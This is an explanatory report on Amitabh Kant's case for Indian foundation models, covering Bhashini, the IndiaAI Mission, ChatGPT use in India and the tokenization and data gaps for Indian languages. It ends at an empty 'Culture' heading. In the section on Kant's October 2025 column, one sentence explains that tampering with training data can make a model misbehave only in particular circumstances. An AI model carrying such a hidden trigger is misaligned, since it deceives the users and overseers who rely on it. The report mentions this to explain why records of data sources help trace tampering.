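# Amitabh Kant on generative AI, Indian foundation models and Indic languages

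## Who is Amitabh Kant, and which Indian AI programmes are at issue?

Amitabh Kant is a retired Indian civil servant who argues that India should build its own artificial intelligence models, train them on Indian data and make them usable in Indian languages. He ran NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, from February 2016 to June 2022. He then served until June 2025 as India's G20 Sherpa, the official who negotiates for the country's leader in the Group of Twenty, a forum of large economies. His argument is about foundation models (often called "foundational models" in India), which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), the kind ChatGPT runs on, which learns by predicting text.

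India's 2011 census counted 22 "scheduled" languages, those named in the Eighth Schedule of the constitution, and 99 others, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026), a paper from the government's Press Information Bureau. Below, "Indic languages" means the languages of India, especially those 22. Two government programmes are meant to bring AI to their speakers. Bhashini, which dates from 2022, offers translation and speech technology. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, pays for computing power, data, training and new models. Both belong to the electronics and IT ministry, and Kant has not headed either.

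### Kant's career and the 2018 strategy

Kant joined the Indian Administrative Service in 1980 and made his name in tourism and industrial policy, with campaigns such as "Incredible India" and "Make in India". AI became part of his work in 2018, when the finance minister, in the budget speech, gave NITI Aayog the job of setting up a national AI programme. In his newspaper column *Embrace Artificial Intelligence on a war footing* that year, Kant attributed the spread of AI to massively parallel computing, better algorithms and the big data that came with the internet. He wrote that error rates in image labelling had dropped from 28.5% to 2.5% since 2010, and cited an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

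NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* followed within months. It picked out healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport as the sectors where AI could do most for society. It also named the obstacles: too few experts, too little usable data, high costs and low awareness, weak rules on privacy and security, and little collaboration. In the introduction, which he signed more than four years before ChatGPT was released, Kant conceded that India was "some distance away" from reliably producing pioneering AI of its own. He therefore argued that its best course was "to maximise the late-movers' advantage" by adapting existing technology to Indian needs. This would help with "leap frogging", which means reaching a newer technology without passing through the stages that other countries went through. India would also build its research capacity so that it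 could compete in the long run.

So in 2018 Kant wanted adaptation immediately and home-grown technology over time. The paper deliberately left out costs and execution, pending wider consultation. The Indian digital rights group SFLC.in writes in its summary, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, that the paper came out as a discussion paper on 4 June 2018 and that Kant said a task force would see to its speedy implementation.

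India held the G20 presidency from December 2022 to November 2023 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Amitabh Kant*). As India's G20 Sherpa, Kant promoted the country's "digital public infrastructure" abroad, an idea that shapes much of his thinking on AI. He left government on 16 June 2025 after 45 years to "embrace new opportunities", according to a post reproduced in Business Standard's *Amitabh Kant steps down as G20 Sherpa* (2025).

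One of those opportunities bears directly on AI. In September 2025 the IT services company HCLTech (2025) made Kant an independent director, a board member from outside the management, for a term that runs to September 2030, according to The Tribune's *HCLTech appoints Amitabh Kant as Independent Director for 5 years* (2025). In June 2026 the company agreed to invest $150 million in Sarvam, a Bengaluru developer of Indian-language models that the IndiaAI Mission also supports, according to HCLTech's *Sarvam raises $234 million in first close of $300 million Series B* (2026). HCLTech also has a commercial partnership with the American AI company Anthropic, so its interests are not limited to Indian models. Still, anything Kant has said in favour of Indian models since September 2025 he has said while a director of a company in that business, and since June 2026 that company has been one of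 the larger investors in it.

### What it takes to build a model

Developers who train a foundation model from scratch first need data. For an LLM, this is a very large body of text, which software splits into short pieces called tokens. A speech model needs recordings, many of them with transcripts. During training, the LLM predicts the next token again and again across the whole body of text, and its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, are changed slightly to improve its predictions. Further training on examples of good answers then turns it into something like an assistant.

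All of this runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Their processing power is usually called "compute", and one GPU working for one hour is a GPU-hour. The work also needs people to clean the data, decide how much of each language goes in, keep hundreds or thousands of chips working together and notice early when a training run is going wrong.

Most developers do something cheaper. They can take an open model, whose parameters have been published, and train it further on Tamil text, for example. This needs far less data and compute, but the new model keeps much of the original's knowledge and many of its gaps, including any left by Tamil text that the original's makers didn't collect. Building an application on someone else's model is cheaper still. The developer trains nothing and instead sends each user's request over the internet to the model's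 owner, through an application programming interface (API), and pays by use. The owner can raise the price, change the model or cut off access.

"Sovereign AI" means AI that a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign firms, but people who use the phrase disagree about how much of the supply chain it has to cover. HCLTech describes Sarvam's models, including the 105-billion-parameter Sarvam 105B, as "all trained from scratch in India". That would mean they weren't adapted from foreign models, though the chips used to train them could still be foreign.

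### Digital public infrastructure

Kant wants AI in India to develop as digital payments did. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between bank accounts in seconds. UPI and Aadhaar, the national identity number, are the standard examples of what Indians call digital public infrastructure (DPI), which means shared digital systems on which public bodies and private firms build services.

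To pay a vegetable seller by phone, a customer opens a payment app, usually a private company's, and scans the seller's code. The app passes the request to a central switch run by a bank-owned non-profit. The switch sends instructions to the customer's bank to debit the money and to the seller's bank to credit it. The customer and seller can use different banks and apps because every participant follows the same technical rules. Companies share this infrastructure and compete on the services they build on it, so a newcomer can offer a better app without first signing up every bank in the country.

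Amitabh Nag, the chief executive of Bhashini and a different person from Kant, describes a similar arrangement for language in Swissnex's *Language AI Helps Include People Across Digital, Language and Literacy Divides*. The bottom layer consists of datasets for each language. Above it are models trained on those datasets, followed by a platform that offers the models through APIs. Start-ups, companies and government departments build applications on the platform and adapt them to their own users. Adding a language means adding one more dataset and one more model.

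Translation is only partly comparable to payments. A transfer either arrives or it doesn't, and people would soon abandon a payment system that got one transfer in ten wrong, whereas a translation can be partly right. Nag argues that, with so many dialects, a team that waited for a perfect system would never reach 1.4 billion people, so Bhashini released tools early and improved them based on use. "We tried to be deployable," he says. UPI's rules can also stay much the same for years, while a language model becomes outdated unless somebody keeps paying to improve it.

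### How Bhashini works

A farmer in Tamil Nadu might ask a phone app, in spoken Tamil, what to do about yellow spots on a rice crop. A speech recognition model first turns the recording into written Tamil, and a machine translation model puts the question into English if the advice on file is in English. The app itself then searches for an answer, perhaps in leaflets from the state agriculture department, and the quality of the result depends on what the department has written. A translation model turns the answer into Tamil, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud, so the farmer doesn't have to type or read anything.

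The Press Information Bureau's *22 Languages, Digitally Reimagined* (2025) lists speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech among the system's components, and a farmers' helpline app, Kisan Sahayata, among the services that use it. Maharashtra's agriculture department has a similar app that gives spoken advice on sowing, pests, weather and market prices.

Each step in a chain like this works on the output of the one before, so errors carry forward. If the recogniser gets the name of a pest wrong, the translator will translate the wrong name. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time and that failures are independent. The whole chain then succeeds 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%.

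A single general LLM can instead take the question in Tamil and compose an answer in Tamil, drawing on its training data, and some models accept and produce speech directly. This removes several steps where errors can occur, but the answer may have no identifiable source, unlike the agriculture department's leaflet. An LLM can also draft the reply from the leaflets while Bhashini's models handle the Tamil. In its usual role, though, Bhashini is a set of specialised tools rather than a single general-purpose model. The government's general-purpose model, BharatGen, is a separate project. A consortium under IIT Bombay, an engineering university, launched it in June 2025 with support for 22 languages.

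Bhashini's models need examples of speech and translation, and for many Indian languages hardly any existed in digital form. Nag says his teams went into the field, found people to speak and transcribed what they said, a method he calls "brute force". Volunteers also contribute through Bhasha Daan, roughly "language donation", a website where they can read sentences aloud, write down what they hear, translate short texts or label pictures. The recordings are used to train speech recognisers, and sentences paired with their translations are used to train translation models. Bhashini Samudaye, a newer platform where companies and universities contribute alongside individuals, has more than 10,000 contributors.

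According to the Press Information Bureau, Bhashini handled voice in 22 languages and text in 36 as of 9 February 2026. It hosted more than 350 models and datasets and had completed over 4 billion "inferences". An inference is one run of one model, so the farmer's single question takes four: one for recognition, two for translation and one for speech. The total averages about 3 million inferences a day since the launch in July 2022, but the number of people behind them is unknown. Six weeks before the February count, the bureau had reported a million downloads, more than 450 active customers and support for 20 languages. The language counts in official papers do not always agree, probably because they cover different services.

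### The IndiaAI Mission

Unlike Bhashini, which supplies finished language tools, the IndiaAI Mission provides what developers need to make new models. Its budget is ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about 104 billion rupees, or about $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of early 2024. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) sets out seven "pillars" for the mission.

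| Pillar | What it is meant to provide |
|---|---|
| Compute | GPU time at a subsidised price |
| Application development | Tools for health, farming, climate, government and assistive learning |
| AIKosh | A shared library of datasets and models |
| Foundation models | Large Indian models that use Indian data and languages |
| FutureSkills | Support for 500 doctoral, 5,000 postgraduate and 8,000 undergraduate students, and training labs in smaller cities |
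| Startup financing | Money for AI start-ups, and help for ten of them to enter the European market |
| Safe and trusted AI | Research on bias, privacy, auditing and related problems |

The compute pillar subsidises GPU rental. The first target was 10,000 GPUs, and by the end of 2025 the pool had 38,000, which users could rent for ₹65 an hour each, well under a dollar. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² operations. A modern data-centre GPU performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training would take around 42,000 GPU-hours and cost about ₹27 lakh at the subsidised price. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the cost would rise a hundredfold, to ₹27 crore. These figures exclude failed runs, experiments,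 data and salaries.

AIKosh addresses the data problem that NITI Aayog listed in 2018. By December 2025 it held over 5,500 datasets and 251 models from 20 sectors, collected from government and other sources. Its 11,000 registered users had made 26,000 downloads, an average of fewer than five per item.

The foundation-model pillar is the closest to Kant's argument. In January 2025 the government called for proposals to build foundation models in India and received more than 500. Over two phases it selected twelve developers rather than commissioning a single national model. They included young companies such as Sarvam, Soket and Gnani, the BharatGen consortium and a research lab of the IT company Tech Mahindra. Models have begun to appear under the scheme, most recently Chariot-1, launched on 26 November 2026 and covered by the news agency IANS in *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation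 models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Its developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, was not on the list of twelve that the Press Information Bureau had published eleven months earlier.

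## What has Kant said since 2023, and has the position changed?

Kant has wanted AI to do much the same things for India since 2023, and he has favoured cheap, open models for as long as he has talked about Indian ones. It is less clear how much of the AI industry he wants India to build for itself. In July 2024 he wanted the country to cover the whole range, and two years later he said it could not lead in everything.

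### 2023 and 2024

On 12 June 2023 in Goa, Kant, then India's G20 Sherpa, told a G20 group of national audit offices that generative AI had "positive as well as disruptive potential". The risks he named included discrimination, fake news and threats to privacy and online safety, according to Business Standard's *AI offers new opportunities, also brings threats to privacy* (2023). He asked G20 countries to leave entrepreneurs free to innovate within an ethical framework, and said governments could reduce the risks only if they had early warning of them. These remarks concerned how governments should handle the technology and did not address who should build it.

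That October Kant spoke about funding for deep tech, meaning companies that depend on new scientific breakthroughs, at an investors' summit called TechSurge. He said that India's success with digital payments made it a "natural ecosystem" for deep tech, but that such companies needed "patient capital" from investors willing to wait years for a return. The Hindu reports that he wanted a "fund of funds" to supply it, with a large share of private foreign money alongside the government's. At the same summit Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, announced a "high powered committee" to explore LLMs and their use in Indian languages.

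Kant is not known to have called for an Indian LLM in 2023. His first known remarks on the subject came in July 2024, when he addressed the Global IndiaAI Summit by video. Inc42's *India Should Evolve Beyond Application-Based Layer, Offer End-to-End AI Capabilities* (2024) paraphrases Kant as saying that India should be more than an "application-based layer" for the rest of the world and should offer "end-to-end AI capabilities". An application layer here means services built on models that belong to others. Kant added that India's chance of becoming a global champion depended above all on core research. He put the country's share of the world's data at 20% and its share of servers at 2%, and called the shortage of computing power "a critical bottleneck".

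In the same speech he promoted the IndiaAI Mission, saying the government would buy more than 10,000 GPUs within 18 months. It comfortably passed that target. He also said that about ₹10,000 crore was for AI start-ups, including more than ₹2,000 crore for deep tech. But ₹10,000 crore is close to the mission's entire budget, and start-ups get only part of that.

At the NDTV World Summit, probably in October 2024, Kant seemed to say the reverse. "All this talk about AI is about LLMs," he complained. He said AI should make a better society and improve human development "in place of creating LLMs", mentioning learning, health and nutrition. The date is uncertain because NDTV's *AI Is Inevitable, Will Bring In New Kinds Of Jobs* is undated. It calls Kant India's G20 Sherpa, a post he left in June 2025, which suggests 2024, but some newspapers kept using the title long afterwards, as Deccan Chronicle's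 *India Gives 33% More Data to ChatGPT Than US* (2026) shows.

### After DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that came close to the best American ones, and it reported a far lower training cost. Kant responded in a column in The Indian Express. According to the summary in The Diplomat's *India's AI Awakening*, he wrote that DeepSeek stood for China's progress in AI and ChatGPT for America's, while India remained mainly a user of both.

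At the launch of a report on India's digital economy early that year, he said more bluntly, "We cannot be colonies of the USA and China." He said sovereign models would help preserve Indian history and culture. Outlook Business' *India Can't be US, China's Colony* (2025) also reports him saying that those who democratised the technology would win the AI race, and that builders of expensive models would lose it.

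Government policy was moving in the same direction. The Diplomat describes India's approach before DeepSeek as largely using AI tools domestically, and reports that the annual allocation for the IndiaAI Mission then rose from about $66 million to about $240 million. Kant had already asked for more than applications six months before DeepSeek's success, but afterward he repeatedly used DeepSeek as an example of a company that had done well with little money and despite American restrictions.

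At Startup Mahakumbh, a start-up fair, on 4 April 2025, Kant said that DeepSeek had spent only $4.5 million and that "this was possible because they embraced open-source technologies". He said Indian start-ups should likewise use their software skills to make do with limited hardware and less energy. Outlook Business' *India Should Embrace Open-Source AI Models* (2025) notes that this differed from the government's view. The IT minister had recently said that India was exploring LLMs of its own because the open models then available might not stay open. Developers can keep using an open model they have downloaded, but they gradually fall behind if its owner stops publishing new versions, a problem Kant's quoted remarks don't address.

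At the same fair, though, he also called for "an end-to-end AI ecosystem and not just the application layer" and said that India had to keep its technological sovereignty. Inc42 reported both remarks in *India Needs Strong Deeptech Foundation To Fuel Startups Growth*. The article is undated, but it places the launch of the dataset library AIKosh, which was on 6 March 2025, in the previous month.

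When Kant spoke in April of "embracing open source", he could have meant building on models that others have published or publishing India's own, as DeepSeek did with its models. By 29 May, at the annual summit of the Confederation of Indian Industry, he was clearly talking about building. He said that India had created its digital public infrastructure with "open source, open API, globally interoperable models", and that this was the way forward in AI too. "Therefore, India must build its foundational model," he said. He expected such models to help other countries as well, by improving learning, health and nutrition, and said that India would draw on its 22 languages and thousands of dialects, according to Greater Kashmir's *India must build AI models to solve world challenges* (2025). After this speech, little of his disagreement with the minister remained, except over how far to trust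 other people's open models in the meantime.

### The fullest statement of the case

Kant set out his three reasons most fully in a Hindustan Times column, *Made in India AI, for India and the world*, published on 1 October 2025, a few weeks after he joined the board of HCLTech.

Kant argues that self-reliance, or *aatmanirbharta*, would stimulate Indian start-ups and attract private investment. He cites China, which had just banned chips from the American company Nvidia to boost its own chip-making. He also says that models attuned to India's languages, history and culture would make AI useful to every Indian. His last reason is national security, for which he wants models with clear records of where their training data came from. Someone who tampers with that data can train a model to misbehave in particular circumstances and behave normally otherwise, and a record of sources makes the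 tampering easier to trace.

Kant also makes his most repeated argument in the column. He writes that OpenAI was spending $1–2 billion a month to attract users with free services, which he calls "predatory pricing". He argues that companies use the data from Indian users to train better closed models, and that India may end up with AI that is "owned by others, and then sold back to us". He still wants India to "adopt the best features of global models, let them work within India", and write rules that encourage both Indian and foreign investment.

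Two months later, at an awards event held by the newspaper Mint, Kant repeated much of the column and said what those rules might be. He said foreign models could operate in India if they ran on infrastructure there, and that no user data from LLM applications should leave the country. Such rules would bring in data-centre investment, but the foreign company would still own the model and set its price, so local hosting alone would not prevent the sale that Kant warns about.

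In IANS's *Amitabh Kant's Warning* (2025), Kant also contrasted India's stock of about 30,000 GPUs with an agreement between OpenAI and Nvidia to create capacity equal to about five million of the latest processors. (The government's figure for India at the end of that month was 38,000 GPUs.) He thought only "massive private sector investment" and foreign direct investment could close the gap. He was still hopeful, because "sometimes those who come second can build faster, learn smarter", as Google did when it overtook earlier search engines. The Indian start-ups he named as promising included Sarvam, in which HCLTech agreed to invest six months later.

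By February 2026 he was making the argument on behalf of poorer countries generally. On a panel called "AI for India's Next Billion" at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he said that AI must be multilingual, accessible, affordable and accountable, according to The Statesman's *Amitabh Kant urges Global South including India to build indigenous AI models* (2026). Infinity Compliance's *India gives 33% more data ChatGPT than US, Amitabh Kant says* (2026) quotes him as saying of ChatGPT, "We are providing more data than the US," and reports that he put the difference at 33%. The previous December he had given 33% as India's lead over the United States in monthly ChatGPT users.

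He concluded that countries of the Global South should build models on their own data and for their own development. Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026) adds that he wanted a public layer of AI, with open APIs, on which private companies could innovate as they had with digital payments. It would be "phygital", a blend of physical and digital. Panchbhai (2026), in *AI Summit 2026*, summarises the speech as a call for India to develop its own AI systems instead of relying solely on tools like ChatGPT.

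### "A champion of some nodes"

Kant made his latest known statement in July 2026 at an event on green development held by the magazine Open. "You can't be a champion of everything," he said. "You have to be a champion of some nodes." He also said that the AI race had only just begun and that "the race is never won by the first mover".

Those are Kant's words. The headline of Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race* is an editor's inference from them. The statements that India's future doesn't depend on "the world's biggest large language model" and that the real question for Kant is whether India can use AI better than any other country are the magazine's paraphrases. The article ends with a line in quotation marks about copying the past, which it introduces as what "Kant's argument suggests". These may be fair readings of Kant, but they aren't evidence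 that he has given up on Indian foundation models.

The magazine also paraphrases his list of India's strengths: a fast-growing pool of AI talent, plentiful data, progressive public policy and data centres that run on renewable energy. A foreign company could use all of these to train a model just as well as an Indian one, by hiring the engineers, collecting the data and renting the data centres. If India became a champion of only those nodes, the result could closely resemble the dependence that Kant described in his October column.

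### What Kant proposes

Most of Kant's practical proposals come from the speeches and the column of late 2025, but a few are older or newer.

| Proposal | When | What Kant has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Patient capital | October 2023 | A fund of funds with private, foreign and government money for slow-growing start-ups |
| Indian foundation models | May 2025 | Models built with open source and open APIs, for uses such as health and education |
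| Data records | October 2025 | Advanced models whose training data can be traced to its source |
| Local hosting | December 2025 | Foreign models allowed, but on infrastructure in India, with no user data leaving |
| Shared data | December 2025 | Easier access to anonymised datasets |
| Public compute | December 2025 | Larger public marketplaces for computing power, alongside private investment |
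| Researchers | December 2025 | National programmes to attract leading AI scientists |
| Public AI layer | February 2026 | Shared, multilingual AI services on which companies can build |
| Education | July 2026 | AI teaching much earlier in schools and colleges |

Several of these proposals would extend what the IndiaAI Mission already does, and Kant's complaint in December was about scale. The hosting rule is different because it would regulate foreign companies, whereas the mission only spends money. It also leaves the most questions open. For example, Kant has not explained whether a foreign company could train a new model in India on Indian conversations and then take the finished model abroad, which would move much of the data's value out of the country without moving the data itself.

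Kant does not mention Bhashini in any of these statements. His demand for AI that works in all of India's languages supports the platform's aims, but it is too little to count as an endorsement of its tools.

### A steady view or a retreat?

On one reading, Kant has consistently wanted Indian models that are cheap, open and useful, with no ambition to build the largest. The best evidence is that he keeps returning to the same three goals of better learning, health and nutrition. At the NDTV summit he said AI should achieve these "in place of creating LLMs", and at the industry summit in May 2025 he gave them as the purpose of Indian foundation models. The NDTV remark therefore looks more like impatience with talk about models for their own sake than opposition to building them. He had also dismissed expensive models at the start of 2025, so his position in July 2026 that India didn't need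 the biggest models was not new.

The other reading is that he has retreated from the whole chain to a few parts of it. He asked for "end-to-end" AI in July 2024 and again in April 2025, and "some nodes" is less than that. How much less depends on what he meant by "end-to-end", which he has not defined. He has given up a great deal if it included chips, but he may have given up nothing if it meant that Indian companies should be able to collect data, train a model and turn it into a service, using imported chips where necessary. The December speech fits this narrower meaning better, since he was then counting on foreign investment to supply the computing power.

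The order of events also suggests that Kant has not simply retreated from his earlier position. The NDTV remark came either three months after the first call for end-to-end AI or, if it dates from 2025, within weeks of the Hindustan Times column. So Kant was playing down LLMs at about the same time as he was calling for Indian AI, well before July 2026. He seems to change his emphasis to suit the audience, and at an event about green cities he was likely to say more about renewable energy than about training models.

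A bigger change came earlier. NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy treated coming late to AI as a reason to adapt other countries' technology first and build up Indian research over time. In December 2025, Kant used the same supposed advantage to argue for building Indian AI urgently. The step from "end-to-end" to "some nodes" is smaller, and may be no change at all, depending on whether foundation models are among the nodes he has in mind. HCLTech's agreement to invest in Sarvam, a month before he spoke, weakly suggests that they are, although an independent director does not necessarily share every judgement behind a company's investments.

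## Does India need its own models to serve its languages and keep the value of its data?

Kant argues that Indians use foreign chatbots heavily, that the companies behind them use the conversations to improve their models, and that these companies will eventually sell the models back to India at high prices. The heavy use is well documented, but there is less evidence for the other two claims.

### Where the 33 per cent comes from

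In December 2025 Kant put India's lead over the United States in monthly ChatGPT users at 33%. By February 2026, as Panchbhai quotes him, he was using the same figure for India's lead in data provided to OpenAI. Outlook Business, covering the same panel, instead reports that India contributes nearly 33% of all the data that global companies use to refine their models. These claims are very different. If the United States supplied 9% of the data, for example, a 33% lead would give India a 12% share. Panchbhai's version is probably what Kant said, since it is a direct quotation and The Statesman reports the same comparison.

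Kant did not say where the user figure came from. The best-known estimate from before his speech, in a report by the investor Mary Meeker, gave India 13.5% of ChatGPT's users and the United States 8.9% (Kanchwala, 2025, *India Leads ChatGPT Usage Globally, Surpasses US By A Fair Margin*). India's share is 52% larger than the American share, which is 34% smaller than India's, so somebody may have reversed the comparison, but this is a guess. *Growing ChatGPT, Perplexity use makes India largest LLM market in the world*, in Daily Excelsior, reports BofA Securities' estimate of 145 million monthly users in India, but that estimate came out two weeks too late to be the source.

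In the week of Kant's February speech, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, second to the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026). By November, OpenAI's managing director for India, Prabhjeet Singh, ranked the country first by weekly users and said its user base had doubled since January. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes that Singh gave neither a starting figure nor a new total. If January's figure was close to February's, the new total would be around 200 million.

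Even an exact count of users would not measure how much training data they provide. If India had 33% more users than the United States, but each American user sent 33% more messages, users in the two countries would send the same number of messages. Some users also don't let OpenAI train on their conversations. The usefulness of the data varies too, and a thousand similar homework questions may teach a model less than one careful correction.

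### What the conversations are worth

Most of what an LLM learns in its initial training comes from web pages, books and other collections of text, which developers can gather whether or not a country's people use chatbots. Conversations with users matter more after that, because developers can learn from them what people ask, where the model fails and which answers users prefer. OpenAI's policy allows it to train on conversations from individual accounts, free or paid, unless the user switches this off. It does not train on data from business customers or developers who use its API unless they agree.

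So Kant is right that ordinary Indian users contribute by default, but it is less clear what they contribute. People aged 18 to 24 send just under half of India's ChatGPT messages, and those aged 18 to 34 send about 80%, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026). Indian users also ask about coding at nearly three times the global median rate. Questions from students and programmers are valuable to OpenAI, but they probably contain little of the village speech that Indian-language models lack.

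Rajeev Sangal, the computer scientist who conceived Bhashini, gives Kant some support. In an interview with Kanavi (2025), *A Revolution In Indian Languages Is Waiting To Be Unleashed*, he says the multinationals have a hundred times more Indian-language data than India's own researchers. He considers that data poor in quality and says the companies took it from their users and the internet. But Bhashini gives away its better data to foreign companies as well as Indian ones. Sangal had doubts about this but accepted it because restrictions "end up denying it to Indian researchers and startups". India's public data would therefore improve foreign models even if no Indians used ChatGPT.

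### Will the price go up?

So far the price has gone down. OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT Go plan in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, under $5, and in November made it free for a year, according to Asia Times. Google offered 500 million customers of the telecom company Reliance Jio 18 months of a Gemini plan worth $400, Khaleej Times reports. In August 2026 OpenAI turned to advertisements for Indian users of the free and Go plans as another source of income. OpenAI says advertisers will not see users' chats, according to Gupta (2026) in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*.

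Today's low prices are consistent with Kant's argument, since a company that planned to charge more later would also start by giving its product away. But the plan works only if rivals disappear or customers find it hard to leave. BofA Securities counted 145 million monthly ChatGPT users in India and 105 million for Gemini, so OpenAI has at least one large competitor there. A student can change chatbots in a minute, so the customers most exposed to a later price rise are those like a hospital that has built its records system around one company's model. When the first free subscriptions ran out in November 2026, Singh was describing the conversion of users into paying subscribers as a challenge, which suggests that the market was not captive.

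The free plans may cause harm sooner by making it hard for Indian companies to charge for anything similar. BofA Securities mentioned this risk to domestic start-ups. Elsewhere, price is already a problem. At Kant's February panel, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that $20 a month was too much for many Kenyans and asked for prices that varied by country.

An Indian model would not by itself keep the value of data with the people who supply it, since its owner could also collect their data and charge them for the result. Manu Chopra, whose company Karya gathers language data in Indian villages, objects to any system in which "communities contribute data and someone else makes all the money". In *AI for India* (2026), a feature in IIT Madras's science magazine Shaastra, he treats sovereignty as a question of how much say each user has over the technology.

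### Why Indian languages are harder

The stronger case for Indian models is based on language. Sangal estimates that all Indian languages together make up less than 0.1% of internet content. A Hindi speaker may type in Devanagari or Latin letters, and switch to English mid-sentence. Prasanta Ghosh, who leads the speech-data project Vaani at the Indian Institute of Science, told Shaastra that the Telugu of Visakhapatnam differs from that of Anantapur or Guntur. Even identifying a language can be difficult, because a speaker of Angika may call it Maithili, which has more prestige.

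Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, add to the problem. Ravindran and Narayanan, in *AI models for India*, give the example of the Tamil word for "book", which changes with its role in the sentence. It is *puttakam* as the subject, *puttakattai* as the object and *puttakattin* for "of the book". A computer stores an English letter as one byte and each Tamil character as three, so "book" takes 4 bytes and *puttakam*, in Tamil script, takes 24. Most tokenizers start from bytes and join the most common sequences into tokens. One built mainly from English text will have a single token for "book" and may need several for each Tamil form.

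Developers pay by the token, so this costs money. OpenAI published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), when it replaced its tokenizer:

| Language | Tokens, old tokenizer | Tokens, new tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 |

At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a million such greetings would have cost $270 in English and $1,590 in Telugu with the old tokenizer. With the new one they would cost $240 and $450. Telugu went from almost six times the price of English to a little under twice, and Hindi from 3.3 times to 1.3. Two months before the new tokenizer came out, *Indic LLM Suite* (Khan and Khapra, 2024) had fairly given wasteful tokenization as its first reason for building Indian models, citing up to four times as many tokens for the same content. A foreign company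 then removed much of that waste for the larger languages by changing its tokenizer.

### Building the data

Khan and Khapra work at AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras. Their article introduced what was then the largest body of training text for Indian languages, with 251 billion tokens in three parts.

| Part | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 64 billion | Websites checked by people, scanned documents and transcripts, including 13 billion tokens of English |
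| Synthetic | 163 billion | English Wikimedia text, translated by machine into 14 Indian languages and then also spelled in Latin letters |
| Unverified | 24 billion | Text from existing multilingual collections |

Almost two-thirds of the collection is therefore translated English. Translation was a sensible way to give a model general knowledge in Tamil or Odia, though Khan and Khapra say it is not ideal. But a model trained on the collection would learn much of what it knows from the same encyclopedia that American models use, which weakens the idea that an Indian model is automatically built on Indian knowledge.

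The verified part is also very uneven across languages. Hindi has 12.6 billion tokens and Bengali 10.6 billion, together nearly half of the Indian-language total. Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri and Santali together have about 34 million, less than 0.1% of the total. Dogri has 60,000, roughly the length of a short novel. Ravindran and Narayanan estimate that a base model like DeepSeek's needs more than a trillion tokens.

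AI4Bharat also made question-and-answer examples for the later stage of training. It generated 74 million pairs from a dictionary-like database of Indian words and collected about 43,000 conversations from volunteers. Because no good Indian model existed to write the replies, the team translated the volunteers' prompts into English, had an English model answer them and translated the answers back.

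Later projects have put more effort into speech. Vaani's collectors showed people in 160 districts up to 2,000 pictures per district and asked them to describe what they saw. This method records unscripted speech and includes people who cannot read. AIKosh, the government's data library, had 7,541 datasets by February 2026, up from about 5,500 two months before, according to the Press Information Bureau. That count includes data of every kind, so it does not measure how much of the gap in Dogri or Santali has been filled.

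### How well do the models do?

In late 2024, researchers at AI4Bharat and IBM published MILU, a set of about 80,000 multiple-choice exam questions in eleven Indian languages, and tested more than 40 models on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, averaging about 74%. Models adapted for particular Indian languages scored only slightly better than guessing. All of these models are now old, and the Indian ones were mostly small models adapted from foreign open ones, so the result is weak evidence about newer models trained from scratch. It does show that training in an Indian language does not make up for a weak underlying model.

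Exam questions do not test everyday cultural knowledge well, so OpenAI tried to measure it with a separate benchmark, IndQA, in November 2025. For IndQA, 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions on subjects such as food, law and literature, in twelve languages including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A model graded the answers against the experts' criteria. GPT-5 scored about 35%. OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its strongest models failed, so the score was bound to be low and cannot be compared fairly with the scores of other companies' models.

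In February 2026, Sarvam said that its 105-billion-parameter model beat Google's Gemini Flash and DeepSeek R1 on several benchmarks. *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026) repeats the claim without scores, and both Google and DeepSeek had better models by then. The most important question for Kant's case is how the best current Indian and foreign models compare on the same questions in the same Indian languages, and these results do not answer it.

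For text, foreign models are probably still weaker in India's smaller languages than in its larger ones. In 2024 Khan and Khapra found that foreign models did well in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Urdu but struggled in Odia, Kashmiri and Dogri. Foreign companies have since worked on the larger languages. Anthropic, for example, has tried to improve its models in ten of them, according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit India pushes for a global AI commons*. Sangal says companies leave out almost a third of India's official languages because there is no market for them. This is the best argument for public funding, although it supports funding data at least as strongly as funding models.

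Speech is further behind. Shaastra reports that most Indian users talk to their phones instead of typing, yet in OpenAI's February report, Indians used every ChatGPT tool except Voice Mode more than the global median. This may be because speech quality is poor, or because ChatGPT's Indian users are mostly young people who are comfortable typing. OpenAI was still building Hindi voices in October, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). Indian companies have been quicker. Gnani's speech model can copy a voice from under ten seconds of audio and use it in up to 12 Indian languages. Sangal says Bhashini's technology is as good as that of the multinationals or better, but Sangal founded the mission and gives no scores to support the claim.

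### Culture

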